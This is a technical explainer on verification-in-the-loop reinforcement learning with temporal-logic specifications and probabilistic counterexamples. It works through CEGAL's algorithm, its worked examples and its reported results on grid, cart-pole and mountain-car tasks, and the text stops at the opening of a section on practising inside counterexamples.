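# Verification-in-the-loop learning with temporal-logic specifications and counterexamples

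## What is checked, and what counts as a counterexample?

Verification-in-the-loop learning is a family of methods for training an agent, such as a robot or a simulated car, to meet a written requirement. In each round of training, a learner proposes a policy, the rule by which the agent chooses its action in each state, and a separate program, the verifier, checks that policy against the requirement. If the policy fails, the verifier returns a counterexample, which is evidence of the violation, and the learner uses it to compute the next policy. The rounds continue until a policy passes or time runs out. Engineers more commonly train first and verify at the end, so a failed check leaves them with a diagnosis but no usable policy.

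The requirement, called the specification, is a formula in a temporal logic, which has operators for time such as "always", "eventually" and "until". The formula has an exact meaning, so a program can decide whether a given behaviour satisfies it.

### The ancestor in program synthesis

The loop comes from program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs. In *Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs*, Solar-Lezama, Tancau and colleagues had the programmer write a specification and a separate "sketch", a program with some details left out. A synthesizer then completed the sketch so that it behaved like the specification. But a specification usually covers far more inputs than a synthesizer can handle at once. Each input adds a constraint, and *Selecting Representative Examples for Program Synthesis* (2017) describes the formula that collects all these constraints as a serious overhead.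 The standard remedy is counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS), which uses two routines. The synthesizer searches for a program that is correct on the few inputs collected so far, and the checker searches for an input on which that program is wrong.

A toy example shows why this can take little computation. Suppose the sketch is "return x times some constant" and the specification requires x + x for every x. If the list of inputs contains only 0, any constant works, and the synthesizer may pick 7. The checker then returns the input 1, for which the program gives 7 instead of 2. With 1 on the list, only the constant 2 works, and the checker finds no more counterexamples, so two inputs are enough to find a program that is correct for every x.

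*Inductive* here means learning from examples, so the idea carries over easily to machine learning. *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (2015) treats CEGIS as one case of a wider scheme in which a learner repeatedly queries an oracle, and analyses how the learner's power depends on the type of counterexample the oracle returns. The type matters a good deal for policies, where a counterexample can be a single run, a set of runs or a piece of the environment model.

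Zhou and Li (2017), in *Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning*, applied the verifier–learner pair to learning from human demonstrations. They say the main difference from CEGIS is that the policy must perform its task well in addition to being correct. A robot that never moves, for example, will satisfy most safety requirements without doing its task.

### The model, the policy and the demonstrations

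A verifier needs a model of the agent's surroundings before it can check anything exhaustively. This is usually a Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states, a set of actions, an initial state, and a transition function T(s, a, s′) that gives the probability of moving from state s to state s′ under action a. Zhou and Li work with deterministic, memoryless policies, so a policy π assigns exactly one action to each state, regardless of what happened earlier. Fixing the policy removes every choice from the MDP and leaves the induced Markov chain, which moves from s to s′ with probability T(s, π(s), s′). A verifier checks a policy by examining this chain. A trajectory is one run through the chain.

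Learning also needs a reward, a number R(s) for being in state s. The value of a policy is the expected sum of rewards along its trajectories, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ for some discount factor γ below 1. In ordinary reinforcement learning the designer supplies the reward, which is harder than it looks. Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a reward function mixes up two problems, stating what the agent should accomplish and giving it hints that help it learn. Some tasks cannot be expressed as such a function at all. If a robot has to go from A to B and then back to A, the right reward in a corridor between them depends on which leg of the trip the robot is on, but a reward that depends only on the current state and action cannot differ between the two legs.

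One way round the design problem is to let somebody show the task. A demonstration is a recorded sequence of states and actions, and inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from a set of demonstrations to a reward that would explain them. Zhou and Li, following earlier work by Abbeel and Ng, assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, R(s) = ω · f(s). Here f(s) is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, for instance the closeness of s to certain landmarks, and ω is an unknown vector of weights with length at most 1. The feature expectations of a policy are then

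μ(π) = E[ f(s₀) + γ f(s₁) + γ² f(s₂) + … ],

the expected discounted total of each feature. With one feature and γ = 0.9, a trajectory on which the feature reads 0, 0, 1 and then 0 for ever contributes 0.81. Averaging such totals over the demonstrations gives an estimate of the expert's feature expectations.

The value of a policy equals ω · μ(π). If a learner's feature expectations are within a distance ε of the expert's, its value is also within ε of the expert's for every permitted ω. Apprenticeship learning relies on this fact, which lets the learner do nearly as well as the expert without anyone knowing the true weights. Its weakness is that experts mostly demonstrate success. Zhou and Li note that even when every demonstration is safe, the agent may learn an unsafe policy, since nothing in the data marks the states to avoid. A counterexample can supply the missing negative example.

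### Three logics for stating the requirement

Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes a single run. Jothimurugan and colleagues give this formula for a warehouse robot with a target location g and obstacles o:

Eventually g ∧ Always ¬o

The symbol ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". A run receives a 1 if it satisfies the formula and a 0 if it does not, and a policy's score is the probability that its run receives a 1. LTL handles order well (visit one place, then another) and can also express endless tasks, such as patrolling an area. It has no operator for probability, so a requirement like "in at least 95% of runs" must be stated outside the formula. It also doesn't measure how well a run satisfies the formula, so a run that passes a centimetre from a shelf and a run that keeps two metres away both receive a 1.

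The form of a counterexample depends on which half of the formula fails. If the robot hits an obstacle, the run up to the collision is a complete counterexample. If "eventually g" fails, the counterexample is an infinite run, because after any finite number of steps the robot might still reach g. A verifier can describe this run finitely by giving a path into a cycle and one turn of the cycle, neither of which reaches g. *Counterexample Generation for Discrete-Time Markov Models* (Ábrahám, Becker and colleagues, 2014) calls this a lasso.

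With unlimited time, it is also true that no finite amount of sampling can reliably determine whether the robot will ever reach g. Suppose that from some state the robot reaches g with a fixed probability at each step and otherwise stays put. It eventually arrives with probability 1 even if that fixed probability is one in a billion, but it never arrives if it is zero. Jothimurugan and colleagues use a similar example to show that no reinforcement learning algorithm can guarantee a near-optimal policy for formulas without a time limit unless it makes further assumptions about the environment. A fixed horizon, such as 64 steps, removes the problem.

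Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) puts the probability inside the formula. Hansson and Jonsson, in *A logic for reasoning about time and reliability*, designed it for statements such as one that a request will receive service within two seconds with a probability of at least 98%. A typical safety requirement for an agent reads

P≤0.05 ( true U≤64 unsafe )

The part in parentheses is a path formula, which is true or false of a single trajectory. The formula φ₁ U≤k φ₂ ("until") means that φ₂ becomes true within k steps and φ₁ holds at every step before that. Since "true" holds everywhere, the path formula here describes any trajectory that reaches an unsafe state within 64 steps. The operator P≤0.05 turns it into a state formula, which is true of a state if the total probability of such trajectories from that state is at most 5%. Plain "until" has no step limit, and the operator X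 refers only to the next state.

PCTL can therefore allow a small risk and specify its size, which LTL cannot do. However, each P in PCTL's grammar applies to a single "until" or "next", so one bound cannot cover the whole warehouse formula. The nearest single formula, with ¬o U g in the parentheses, does not require the robot to avoid obstacles after it reaches its target. Like LTL, PCTL also does not measure how close a trajectory came to failure.

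The meaning of the formula also depends on the model it is applied to. On an induced Markov chain, the probability is a single number. For an MDP whose choices are still open, *Probabilistic Counterexample Guidance for Safer Reinforcement Learning (Extended Version)* (Ji and Filieri, 2023) uses the standard reading that the bound must hold under every possible policy, which is a far stronger requirement than the safety of one particular policy.

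Signal temporal logic (STL) is for real-valued quantities that change over time, such as positions, speeds and joint angles. Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis (2021), in *Learning from Demonstrations using Signal Temporal Logic*, state obstacle avoidance as

G ( d ≥ 1 )

where d is the distance to the nearest obstacle and G means "always", over a time interval that one attaches to the operator. F, for "eventually", takes an interval in the same way. STL has no probability operator, so a formula judges one trajectory at a time. But it can grade that trajectory. Besides the verdict of true or false, each formula yields a number, its robustness, which is positive when the trajectory satisfies the formula and negative when it violates it.

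The robustness of a basic condition such as d ≥ 1 is d − 1, the margin by which it holds. "Not" flips the sign, "and" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" takes the larger. "Always" takes the minimum over its time interval, and "eventually" takes the maximum. Suppose the rule is "always d ≥ 1" and a robot passes an obstacle at distances 3, 2 and 1.5. The margins are 2, 1 and 0.5, so the trajectory satisfies the rule with robustness 0.5. If the last distance had been 0.4, the robustness would have been −0.6.

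Because the score is a minimum, it reflects only the worst moment, so a robot that stays at distance 1.5 throughout also scores 0.5. Suppose the same robot must also come within 1 unit of its goal, and its distances from the goal are 4, 2 and 0.8. The margins are then −3, −1 and 0.2. "Eventually" takes their maximum, 0.2, and the whole requirement scores min(0.5, 0.2) = 0.2. Taking the smaller margin makes sense when both are distances, but if one is in metres and the other in seconds, the smaller number need not be the more serious one. Puranic and colleagues mention mapping robustness values into a common range before adding them.

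### Working out a counterexample to a probability bound

It is less obvious what counts as a counterexample to a PCTL bound, so an example small enough to compute by hand helps. Suppose a policy induces the following chain. From the initial state s₀, the agent moves to s₁ with probability 0.5, to an unsafe state with probability 0.1 and to the goal with probability 0.4. From s₁, it moves to the unsafe state with probability 0.3 and to the goal with probability 0.7. Runs end in the goal or the unsafe state. The requirement is that the probability of reaching the unsafe state is at most 0.2.

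Write p(s) for the probability of ever reaching the unsafe state from s. Then p(unsafe) = 1 and p(goal) = 0, and for every other state p(s) is the average of p over its successors, weighted by the transition probabilities:

p(s₁) = 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3

p(s₀) = 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.25

The policy fails because 0.25 exceeds 0.2. A real chain has cycles, so its equations depend on one another and the model checker has to solve them together. Ábrahám and colleagues report that dedicated tools such as PRISM check models with millions of states fairly quickly. A step limit can change the verdict. The agent reaches the unsafe state within one step with probability only 0.1, so the policy would meet the 0.2 bound if the requirement covered only that step.

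The verifier must now return both paths to the unsafe state, because neither alone violates the requirement that the probability of reaching it be at most 0.2. The path s₀ → s₁ → unsafe has probability 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, and the path s₀ → unsafe has probability 0.10. Their total is 0.25, which exceeds the limit.

*Counterexample Generation in Probabilistic Model Checking* (Han, Katoen and Damman, 2009) builds its definitions on this observation. An evidence is a violating path cut off when it first reaches the bad state. A counterexample is a set of evidences whose total probability exceeds the bound. It is minimal if no counterexample has fewer paths, and a minimal counterexample is smallest if no other minimal one has a higher total probability. In the example, the pair of paths is the only counterexample for a bound of 0.2. For a bound of 0.12, the path through s₁ is a counterexample on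 its own, and it is both minimal and smallest. For a bound of 0.08, either path alone is a minimal counterexample, but only the one through s₁ is smallest.

To find a smallest counterexample, Han and colleagues treat the chain as a graph in which each transition with probability p has length −log p. Adding lengths then corresponds to multiplying probabilities, so the most probable path is the shortest. In the example, the path through s₁ has length about 1.90 and the direct path about 2.30. The algorithm lists paths from shortest to longest and stops when their total probability exceeds the bound.

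This list can be very long. For a protocol by which computers in a ring elect a leader, Han and colleagues found that the number of paths in a counterexample can grow doubly exponentially with parameters such as the number of processes. If the requirement sets a strict bound, the list may even have to be infinite. Ábrahám and colleagues give the example of a system that, at each step, moves to a target state with probability 0.5 and otherwise stays where it is. It reaches the target with probability 1, which violates the requirement "less than 1", but the probabilities of any finite set of paths add up to less than 1, so no finite set can show the violation.

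The alternative is to return a critical subsystem, a fragment of the chain in which the probability of reaching a bad state already exceeds the bound. In the hand-worked chain, s₀, s₁ and the unsafe state still give a probability of 0.25 without the goal and everything that leads to it. The fragment represents every violating path inside it, however many there are. Ji and Filieri define their counterexamples as small submodels of this kind because they want an environment in which the agent can practise rather than a list of its failures. For models with open choices, however, finding a smallest critical subsystem is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm solves all cases quickly.

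Either form takes extra work after the check. Ábrahám and colleagues wrote in 2014 that no algorithm yet produced probabilistic counterexamples during model checking itself, so when a policy failed, the verifier needed one computation to establish the violation and another to explain it. The counterexample also doesn't determine which repair the learner should make. In the example, a new policy could send either the path through s₁ or the direct path to the goal instead, leaving a risk of 0.10 or 0.15 respectively. Both repairs satisfy the bound of 0.2, so the learner has to choose between them using the task's reward or demonstrations.

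### Three kinds of check

The analysis of the worked chain depended on knowing its probabilities. Model checking needs such a model and covers all of its runs, including those nobody would think to try. A pass proves that the model satisfies the specification, but the model may not match the real environment. This is a serious concern when the probabilities are estimates or when a small finite abstraction represents a continuous world.

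Falsification needs only a simulator in which the policy can run, not the transition probabilities. It searches for a run that breaks the requirement. Suppose the requirement on the example chain were that the agent never reach the unsafe state. A single run that reached it would then be a full counterexample, and ten random runs would all miss it with probability 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%. If the unsafe probability were one in a thousand, a thousand random runs would all miss it about 37% of the time. A search that steers towards low robustness can do better than random sampling, but failing to find a bad run doesn't prove that none exists. If the requirement instead allows the policy to fail in up to 20% of its runs, finding one bad run doesn't show a violation. Counting failures over many random runs gives an estimate of the failure probability. After 100 runs of the example chain, its standard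 error would be about four percentage points, too large to separate 0.25 from 0.2 with much confidence.

Evaluating a single trajectory is the least demanding check. The robustness of 0.5 computed above is exact, and such scores take so little computation that they can be calculated for every demonstration or training episode, which is why Puranic and colleagues can use them to rank demonstrations. But the score gives no information about what the same policy will do on its next run.

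The literature uses these names less strictly. Puranic and colleagues call their training procedure a "verification-in-the-loop method", the same phrase that Zhou and Li use for model checking inside the training loop. But their procedure evaluates the robustness of the agent's partial trajectory at each step, and they concede in a footnote that "the ideal procedure would involve verification, but we just empirically verify". The example chain shows the difference. Three out of four of its runs never reach the unsafe state and would pass a check of the single trajectory, but the policy that produced them fails its bound.

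## How does counterexample-guided apprenticeship learning work, and what did it achieve?

Zhou and Li's counterexample-guided apprenticeship learning (CEGAL) algorithm uses the model checker's counterexamples to revise its estimate of the reward. Zhou and Li introduce it with a small grid on which ordinary apprenticeship learning fails badly.

An agent starts in the upper-left corner of an 8 × 8 grid and has to reach the lower-right corner. At each step it can stay or move to a neighbouring cell, but with a 20% chance it moves at random instead. Some cells are unsafe, and the specification limits the probability of entering one within 64 steps. The expert follows the optimal policy for a reward map that the learner cannot see, and even this policy has a 24.6% chance of entering an unsafe cell.

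Zhou and Li ran ordinary apprenticeship learning on 10,000 demonstrations by this expert, none of which entered an unsafe cell. The learned policy enters one with probability 82.6%, more than three times the expert's probability.

The demonstrations cannot be a fair sample of the expert's runs. Ten thousand ordinary runs with a 24.6% risk would include about 2,460 accidents, so somebody must have kept only the successful ones. The learner became so much worse than its teacher because of how apprenticeship learning uses the demonstrations, not because of this selection.

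### How apprenticeship learning imitates an expert

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had tasks like highway driving in mind. A competent driver trades off speed, distance from other cars and choice of lane, but could hardly write down the exact weight of each. Their algorithm avoids the need for correct weights by searching for a policy whose feature expectations lie within ε of the expert's. It works as follows:

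1. Choose any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights ω, with length at most 1, under which the expert outperforms every policy found so far by the largest possible margin. In symbols, maximise over ω the smallest value of ω · (μE − μπ), where μE stands for the expert's feature expectations and μπ for those of a policy π found earlier.
3. If the margin is at most ε, stop.
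4. Otherwise, compute the optimal policy for the reward ω · f(s), add it to the collection and return to step 2.

Each policy can be pictured as a point in a space with one axis per feature. The margin in step 2 is the distance from the expert's point to the nearest mixture of the points found so far, and ω points from that mixture towards the expert. Each round therefore searches for a policy that lies further in that direction. A support vector machine, a standard classification method, uses the same calculation to find the boundary between two classes of data.

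The algorithm ends with a collection of policies. Abbeel and Ng suggest that a person test them and pick one, or that the agent mix them. To mix two policies, the agent tosses a biased coin at the start of each run and follows the chosen policy until the end. The mixture's feature expectations are the average of the two policies' feature expectations, weighted by the coin's probabilities.

They also prove how many demonstrations are enough. With n features, the result holds with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of demonstrations is at least

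(2n / (ε(1 − γ))²) × ln(2n/δ).

The grid has four features, and Zhou and Li's experiments use γ = 0.99 and ε = 10. With these values, about 4,060 demonstrations are enough for 95% confidence, so 10,000 would have been plenty if they had been a fair sample.

Nothing in the method favours safe behaviour. Abbeel and Ng tested it in a driving simulator, where one of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles. The algorithm reproduced all five, including one in which the aim was to hit as many cars as possible. For that style, it learned a reward weight of +0.234 on collisions. They stress that the learned weights need not match the expert's real reward, since the guarantee covers only the policy's performance.

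In the same experiment, however, the style that avoided collisions had a learned collision weight of −0.077, although its demonstration contained no collisions. The negative weight came from comparing the demonstration with the candidate policies. If a candidate hits cars and the expert does not, μE − μπ is negative for the collision feature, so step 2 can give collisions a negative weight. Demonstrations that don't contain a mistake can therefore teach the learner to avoid it, but only when the candidates make that mistake often enough to change their feature totals noticeably.

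On the grid this correction evidently failed. In the learned reward map the goal area has a high value, but the unsafe cells look much like their neighbours. Zhou and Li attribute this to the lack of negative examples. The method's tolerance probably contributes too. With γ = 0.99 the discounted total of a feature can reach 100, and the algorithm accepts a policy whose totals are within a distance of 10 from the expert's. One step in an unsafe cell adds at most 1 to any total, so an agent could cross two or three unsafe cells, wait at the goal, and have nearly the same totals as an agent that went round them. Feature expectations roughly measure how long an agent spends near something, but under the PCTL formula a run counts as a violation if it enters an unsafe cell even once.

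### What CEGAL adds to the loop

CEGAL needs the transition probabilities, the features, the demonstrations, a PCTL specification and one policy that already satisfies the specification. It maintains a set of safe policies, which starts with only that policy, and a set of counterexamples, which starts empty. Ordinary apprenticeship learning produces the first candidate policy.

In each round, the model checker PRISM computes the candidate's probability of reaching an unsafe state. If the candidate meets the bound, the algorithm returns it when its feature expectations are within ε of the expert's and otherwise adds it to the safe set. If the candidate exceeds the bound, a second program, COMICS, generates a minimal counterexample. The algorithm computes μcex, the expected feature totals over the counterexample's paths, and adds it to the counterexample set.

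The learner now looks for new weights. It maximises over ω the smallest value of

ω · [ k(μE − μπ) + (1 − k)(μπ̃ − μcex) ]

where π and π̃ are policies from the safe set, which may be different, and cex is one of the counterexamples. The length of ω is again at most 1. The optimal policy for these weights is the next candidate.

The first difference, μE − μπ, comes from Abbeel and Ng's method and pulls the learner towards the expert. The second, μπ̃ − μcex, points from the counterexamples towards the policies known to be safe. The number k, between 0 and 1, weights the two, and at k = 1 the second difference disappears. Even then, CEGAL compares the expert only with safe policies. Abbeel and Ng's method adds every candidate policy to the collection used for this comparison, but CEGAL keeps only the counterexample from an unsafe candidate.

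This is a rather coarse use of a counterexample, because the learner receives only the average feature totals of its paths. The paths themselves show the order in which the agent visited states and where it could have turned away. If half the paths run through one hazard and half through another, their average may describe neither very well.

Because of that coarseness, the list of paths need not be complete. A complete list can take a lot of computation when the bound is loose, since many paths are then needed to exceed it. Zhou and Li suggest computing the list with a smaller bound, which keeps only the more probable paths. The shorter list may no longer prove the violation, but the model checker has already established the violation, and the learner needs only a direction to avoid.

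### An example with two features

Suppose there are two features, closeness to the goal and closeness to a hazard, with totals scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The expert spends most of its time at the goal but passes fairly near the hazard, so its feature expectations are (0.8, 0.1). The initial safe policy stays well away from the hazard but makes little progress toward the goal, so its feature expectations are (0.2, 0). The first candidate policy has failed its check, and the paths in its counterexample average (0.9, 0.7).

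The two differences in the objective are then

μE − μπ = (0.8, 0.1) − (0.2, 0) = (0.6, 0.1)

μπ̃ − μcex = (0.2, 0) − (0.9, 0.7) = (−0.7, −0.7)

With only one safe policy and one counterexample, the best ω points in the direction of their weighted sum. At k = 0.8, for instance, the sum is 0.8 × (0.6, 0.1) + 0.2 × (−0.7, −0.7) = (0.34, −0.06). Scaling the vector to length 1 doesn't change which policy is optimal, so the table gives it unscaled.

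| k | Weight on the goal | Weight on the hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 0.8 | 0.34 | −0.06 |
| 0.5 | −0.05 | −0.30 |

At k = 1 the learner uses only the expert and the safe policy. The expert went closer to the hazard than the safe policy did, so closeness to the hazard earns a small reward. At k = 0.8 the counterexample has enough influence that the hazard is penalised, while the goal is still worth reaching. At k = 0.5 the goal is penalised too, because the failing paths also went near it and the objective penalises everything they have in excess of the safe policy. The agent then does best by staying away from both.

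So the useful values of k lie between about 0.54 and 0.875, because a lower value gives the goal a negative weight and a higher one gives the hazard a positive weight. The range depends on the policies and counterexamples found so far, so nobody can set k in advance, and CEGAL adjusts it using the verification results.

### How the algorithm adjusts k

The value of k starts at 1, with a lower bound of 0. After each failed check, k moves part of the way down to the lower bound:

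new k = α × lower bound + (1 − α) × k

Zhou and Li set the step length α to 0.5, so each failure halves the gap between k and its lower bound. Starting at k = 1 with a lower bound of 0, repeated failures reduce k to 0.5, 0.25 and so on. When a candidate passes but is not close enough to the expert, the lower bound rises to the current k, and k returns to 1. If this happens at k = 0.5, the learner tries k = 1 again with the enlarged safe set. If the new candidate fails, k falls to 0.75, halfway between 0.5 and 1.

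In the example with two features, the return to 1 matters because the first failure lowers k from 1 to 0.5, which skips the whole useful range. The resulting policy avoids both the goal and the hazard, so it would probably pass the check without doing the task. After the pass, k goes back to 1, and one more failure lowers it to 0.75. If the two differences had stayed the same, the weights at k = 0.75 would be about (0.28, −0.10), which again favour the goal and penalise the hazard. In a real run both sets have grown by then, so the numbers would be different.

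The search ends when a candidate fails while k is within a small distance σ of the lower bound. The algorithm then returns the member of the safe set whose feature expectations are closest to the expert's. If σ = 10⁻⁵ and no candidate passes, the search ends at the eighteenth failure. Every pass raises the lower bound by at least (1 − α)σ, so the search must eventually end. But this limit allows as many as 200,000 increases at these settings, so it is a poor guide to practical running time. Zhou and Li stopped their experiments after 50 rounds.

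Once a candidate has passed at some k, the algorithm doesn't try lower values again. This makes sense if a lower k always gives a safer policy that does less of the task. But the weights also depend on the growing sets of policies and counterexamples, and the proof doesn't show that risk rises steadily with k.

### The theorem and the safe policy it needs

Zhou and Li prove that if the initial policy satisfies the specification, the policy CEGAL returns also satisfies it and matches the expert's feature expectations at least as closely as the initial policy does.

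The proof considers the two ways the algorithm can end. It may stop early and return a candidate that has just passed the check and is within ε of the expert. In that case the initial policy must have been more than ε away, since otherwise the algorithm would have returned it at once. Or the algorithm may return the member of the safe set closest to the expert. Every member of that set has passed the check, and the initial policy is one of them, so the returned policy cannot be further from the expert than the initial policy is.

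The initial policy is often easy to find. On the grid, an agent that stays in its starting cell is perfectly safe. A more careful choice is the policy with the lowest possible risk, which the tool PRISM-games can compute from the model. Computing it also shows whether the specification is achievable, because if the lowest possible risk exceeds the bound, no policy can satisfy the specification.

In the worst case, CEGAL returns the initial policy, under which the robot stands still. Zhou and Li point out that there may be no policy that both satisfies the specification and comes within ε of the expert. On the grid, the expert's own policy breaks any bound below 24.6%. They therefore drop the ε requirement and look for the closest safe policy they can find. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that this is the closest one that exists. If the robot stands still, the task may be impossible under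 the bound, or the search may have missed a solution.

The safety proof does not depend on the counterexamples. A program that started with the same safe policy, generated candidates at random and returned the closest one that passed the check would have the same guarantee, because it too would never return a policy that had failed. The counterexamples are meant to make the returned policy useful, and whether they do has to be judged from the experiments.

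### Results on the grid, the cart-pole and the mountain car

On the grid, CEGAL met both of the risk bounds for which Zhou and Li report results. Its policy had a risk of 19.0% with a bound of 20%, and 4.2% with a bound of 5%. The new reward map gives the unsafe regions low values, which the map from ordinary apprenticeship learning did not. Zhou and Li give no figure for how well these two policies reach the goal. The features also made the task easier. Each of the four measures closeness to one of the cells with the highest or lowest rewards in the expert's map, so two of them identify the worst cells before learning begins. The learner still has to discover that being close to these cells is bad, but not where they are.

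The other two tasks are standard problems from OpenAI Gym, a collection of simulated environments. Their states are continuous and the learner does not know the exact dynamics, so Zhou and Li built a finite MDP from sampled data. The risks in the tables below are exact for this MDP, which may differ from the simulator. The step counts are averages over 5,000 runs in the simulator.

In the cart-pole task, a cart moves left or right to keep a pole upright for up to 200 steps. A state is unsafe if the pole leans at least 20° to one side while the cart is at least 0.3 from the centre on the same side. The learner received 2,000 demonstrations in which the pole stayed up for all 200 steps without reaching an unsafe state.

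| Policy | Risk of an unsafe state | Average steps (more is better) | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apprenticeship learning alone | 49.1% | 165 | 2 |
| Safest policy | 0.0% | 8 | – |
| CEGAL, bound 30% | 17.2% | 121 | 10 |
| CEGAL, bound 25% | 9.3% | 136 | 14 |
| CEGAL, bound 20% | 17.2% | 122 | 10 |
| CEGAL, bound 15% | 6.9% | 118 | 22 |
| CEGAL, bound 10% | 7.2% | 136 | 22 |
| CEGAL, bound 5% | 0.04% | 83 | 50 |

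The safest policy lets the pole fall, which ends the run after 8 steps, before the cart gets far enough from the centre for the lean to count as unsafe. CEGAL performed far better at every bound. At the 10% bound, it cut the risk from 49.1% to 7.2% and still balanced the pole for 136 steps, compared with 165 for the unsafe policy.

In the mountain-car task, a car in a valley has to reach the top of the right-hand slope within 66 steps. The car's engine is too weak for it to drive straight up, so it first has to swing back and forth to gain speed. Zhou and Li added speed limits near both edges of the track. The expert took 40 steps on average, and none of its 2,000 demonstrations broke a limit.

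| Policy | Risk of breaking a speed limit | Average steps (fewer is better) | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apprenticeship learning alone | 69.2% | 54 | 50 |
| Safest policy | 0.0% | Fails | – |
| CEGAL, bound 60% | 43.4% | 57 | 9 |
| CEGAL, bound 50% | 47.2% | 55 | 17 |
| CEGAL, bound 40% | 29.3% | 61 | 26 |
| CEGAL, bound 30% | 18.9% | 64 | 17 |
| CEGAL, bound 20% | 4.9% | Fails | 40 |

Ordinary apprenticeship learning had not come within ε of the expert after 50 rounds. Its policy drove the car fast up the left-hand slope to gain as much height as possible, which explains the high risk. CEGAL again met every bound, but the bounds here are very loose. Few people would call a car safe if it broke the speed limit in a third of its runs. At a bound of 20%, the car never reached the top in time.

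Zhou and Li attribute the loss of performance at strict bounds to the tighter safety condition, which leaves the agent fewer policies to choose from. This is true in general, since every policy that meets a 5% bound also meets a 30% bound, but it may not be the whole reason here. The demonstrations are thousands of runs that completed the task without a violation, and on the mountain car they did so in 40 steps rather than 64. If those runs are typical of the expert, then good performance at low risk is possible and the learner failed to find it. But the demonstrations may be a selection of lucky runs, as on the grid, or there may be no deterministic policy on the finite model that can do what the expert did.

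Tightening the bound also did not consistently lower the risk or worsen task performance. On the cart-pole, the policy for the 10% bound is both safer and better at the task than the policy for the 30% bound, and it also satisfies the 30% bound. On the mountain car, tightening the bound from 60% to 50% raised the risk from 43.4% to 47.2%. So CEGAL did not always return the best policy available under a given bound, at least as measured by steps. The order in which counterexamples arrive probably contributes to this, since each one changes the weights for the next candidate. The policies are also deterministic, so a small change in the weights can switch the agent to a very different route. Zhou and Li report only one learned policy for each bound, and without repeated training it's hard to tell whether a difference comes from the bound or from how that particular search happened to go.

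### Which comparisons are missing?

Zhou and Li compare CEGAL only with plain apprenticeship learning, which ignores the specification, and with the safest policy, which ignores the task. Almost any sensible compromise would fall between these two.

One such compromise is to choose randomly between the unsafe policy and the safest policy for each run, as Abbeel and Ng do when they mix policies. The mixture's risk and average number of steps are then weighted averages of the two policies' figures in the tables. On the cart-pole, CEGAL found clearly better policies than this mixing could. A mixture with a risk of 17.2% would keep the pole up for about 63 steps, while CEGAL managed 121 at the same risk. At 7.2%, the mixture would manage about 31 steps and CEGAL managed 136.

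On the mountain car task, by contrast, 9 to 26 rounds of learning from counterexamples did about as well as choosing at random between the two policies in the first rows of the table. If a failed run counts as 66 steps, the limit at which the task ends, a mixture of those policies with a risk of 47.2% averages about 58 steps, compared with CEGAL's 55. At 29.3% both average about 61, and at 18.9% the mixture averages 63 and CEGAL 64. The comparison is rough because counting failed runs this way is an assumption, and the mixture is not a deterministic policy of the type that CEGAL searches for.

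A more informative comparison would isolate the effect of the counterexamples. The specification already labels the unsafe states, so a designer could subtract the same penalty from the reward in each of them, learn a policy, check it, and raise the penalty until a policy passes. This loop would use the model checker only to test whether each policy meets the specification. With the same safe policy to fall back on, it would have the same safety guarantee as CEGAL. If CEGAL did better than this loop, the difference would be a fair measure of what the counterexamples contribute.

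One could also put the safety requirement directly into the optimisation. In 2004, Abbeel and Ng suggested reformulating apprenticeship learning as a linear program whose variables are the rates at which the agent visits each state and takes each action. Constraints on where the agent spends its time are easy to add to such a program. Abbeel and Ng thought an exact solution was feasible only for small MDPs, but Zhou and Li's grids are all fairly small.

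They discuss a closely related earlier algorithm by Shiarlis and colleagues, which learns from both failed and successful demonstrations. They object that it needs many failed demonstrations, which can be very costly to obtain. A model checker computes counterexamples from a model, so no failures have to be recorded in practice. This is a real advantage, but it depends on having a good enough model.

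### Running times

Zhou and Li measured how long each part of a round takes as the grid grows, using a desktop computer with a four-core processor. The table gives average times in seconds.

| Grid | States | Computing the policy | Computing its feature expectations | Model checking | Generating the counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8 | 64 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.39 | 0.014 |
| 16 × 16 | 256 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.43 | 0.014 |
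| 32 × 32 | 1,024 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 3.12 | 0.035 |
| 64 × 64 | 4,096 | 6.52 | 25.88 | 22.88 | 1.59 |

Model checking takes nearly all the time on the smallest grid. On the largest, computing the feature expectations takes longer than model checking. The four parts of a round together take about 57 seconds there, so fifty such rounds would take roughly 47 minutes. Generating a counterexample to explain a failed check takes less than 3% of the total time at every grid size.

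The growth in time per round is more worrying than the times themselves. Quadrupling the number of states from 1,024 to 4,096 multiplies the time per round by about 17. A grid of 4,096 cells is still very small for robotics, where each additional joint or sensor multiplies the number of states.

### An extension to two agents

*Safety-Aware Multi-Agent Apprenticeship Learning* (Zhao, 2022), a master's project report at Imperial College London, extends CEGAL to several agents in the same environment. It replaces the MDP with a Markov game, in which the next state depends on the actions of all agents, and the model checker checks each agent's policy against the specification.

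The experiment put two agents on an 8 × 8 grid, and the specification limited each agent's probability of entering the unsafe area to 25%. Without the specification, the probabilities were 92% and 87%. With it, they fell to 34% and 26%, which still exceed the limit. Zhao states the same guarantee as the single-agent theorem, under which the returned policies should satisfy the specification, but doesn't explain why these policies don't.

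To keep the problem manageable, Zhao assumed that the two agents act independently and never interact. The experiment therefore leaves out collisions and coordination, the main reasons for studying several agents together, but it must still include every combination of their positions. Two agents on the 8 × 8 grid have 64² = 4,096 joint states, and a round takes nearly as long as on Zhou and Li's 64 × 64 grid. A 16 × 16 grid has 65,536 joint states, and the measured parts of a single round take about an hour and three quarters in total.

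## How can counterexamples train an agent that has no human demonstrations?

CEGAL needs demonstrations, exact transition probabilities and a policy that already meets the specification. A robot in an unfamiliar place may have none of these. It can still learn by trial and error, but its early errors are real accidents. Ji and Filieri use counterexamples to make these accidents rarer. Their agent builds a model from its own experience, and when it fails too often, it practises inside a small part of that model where failure is likely.

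### Practising inside a counterexample

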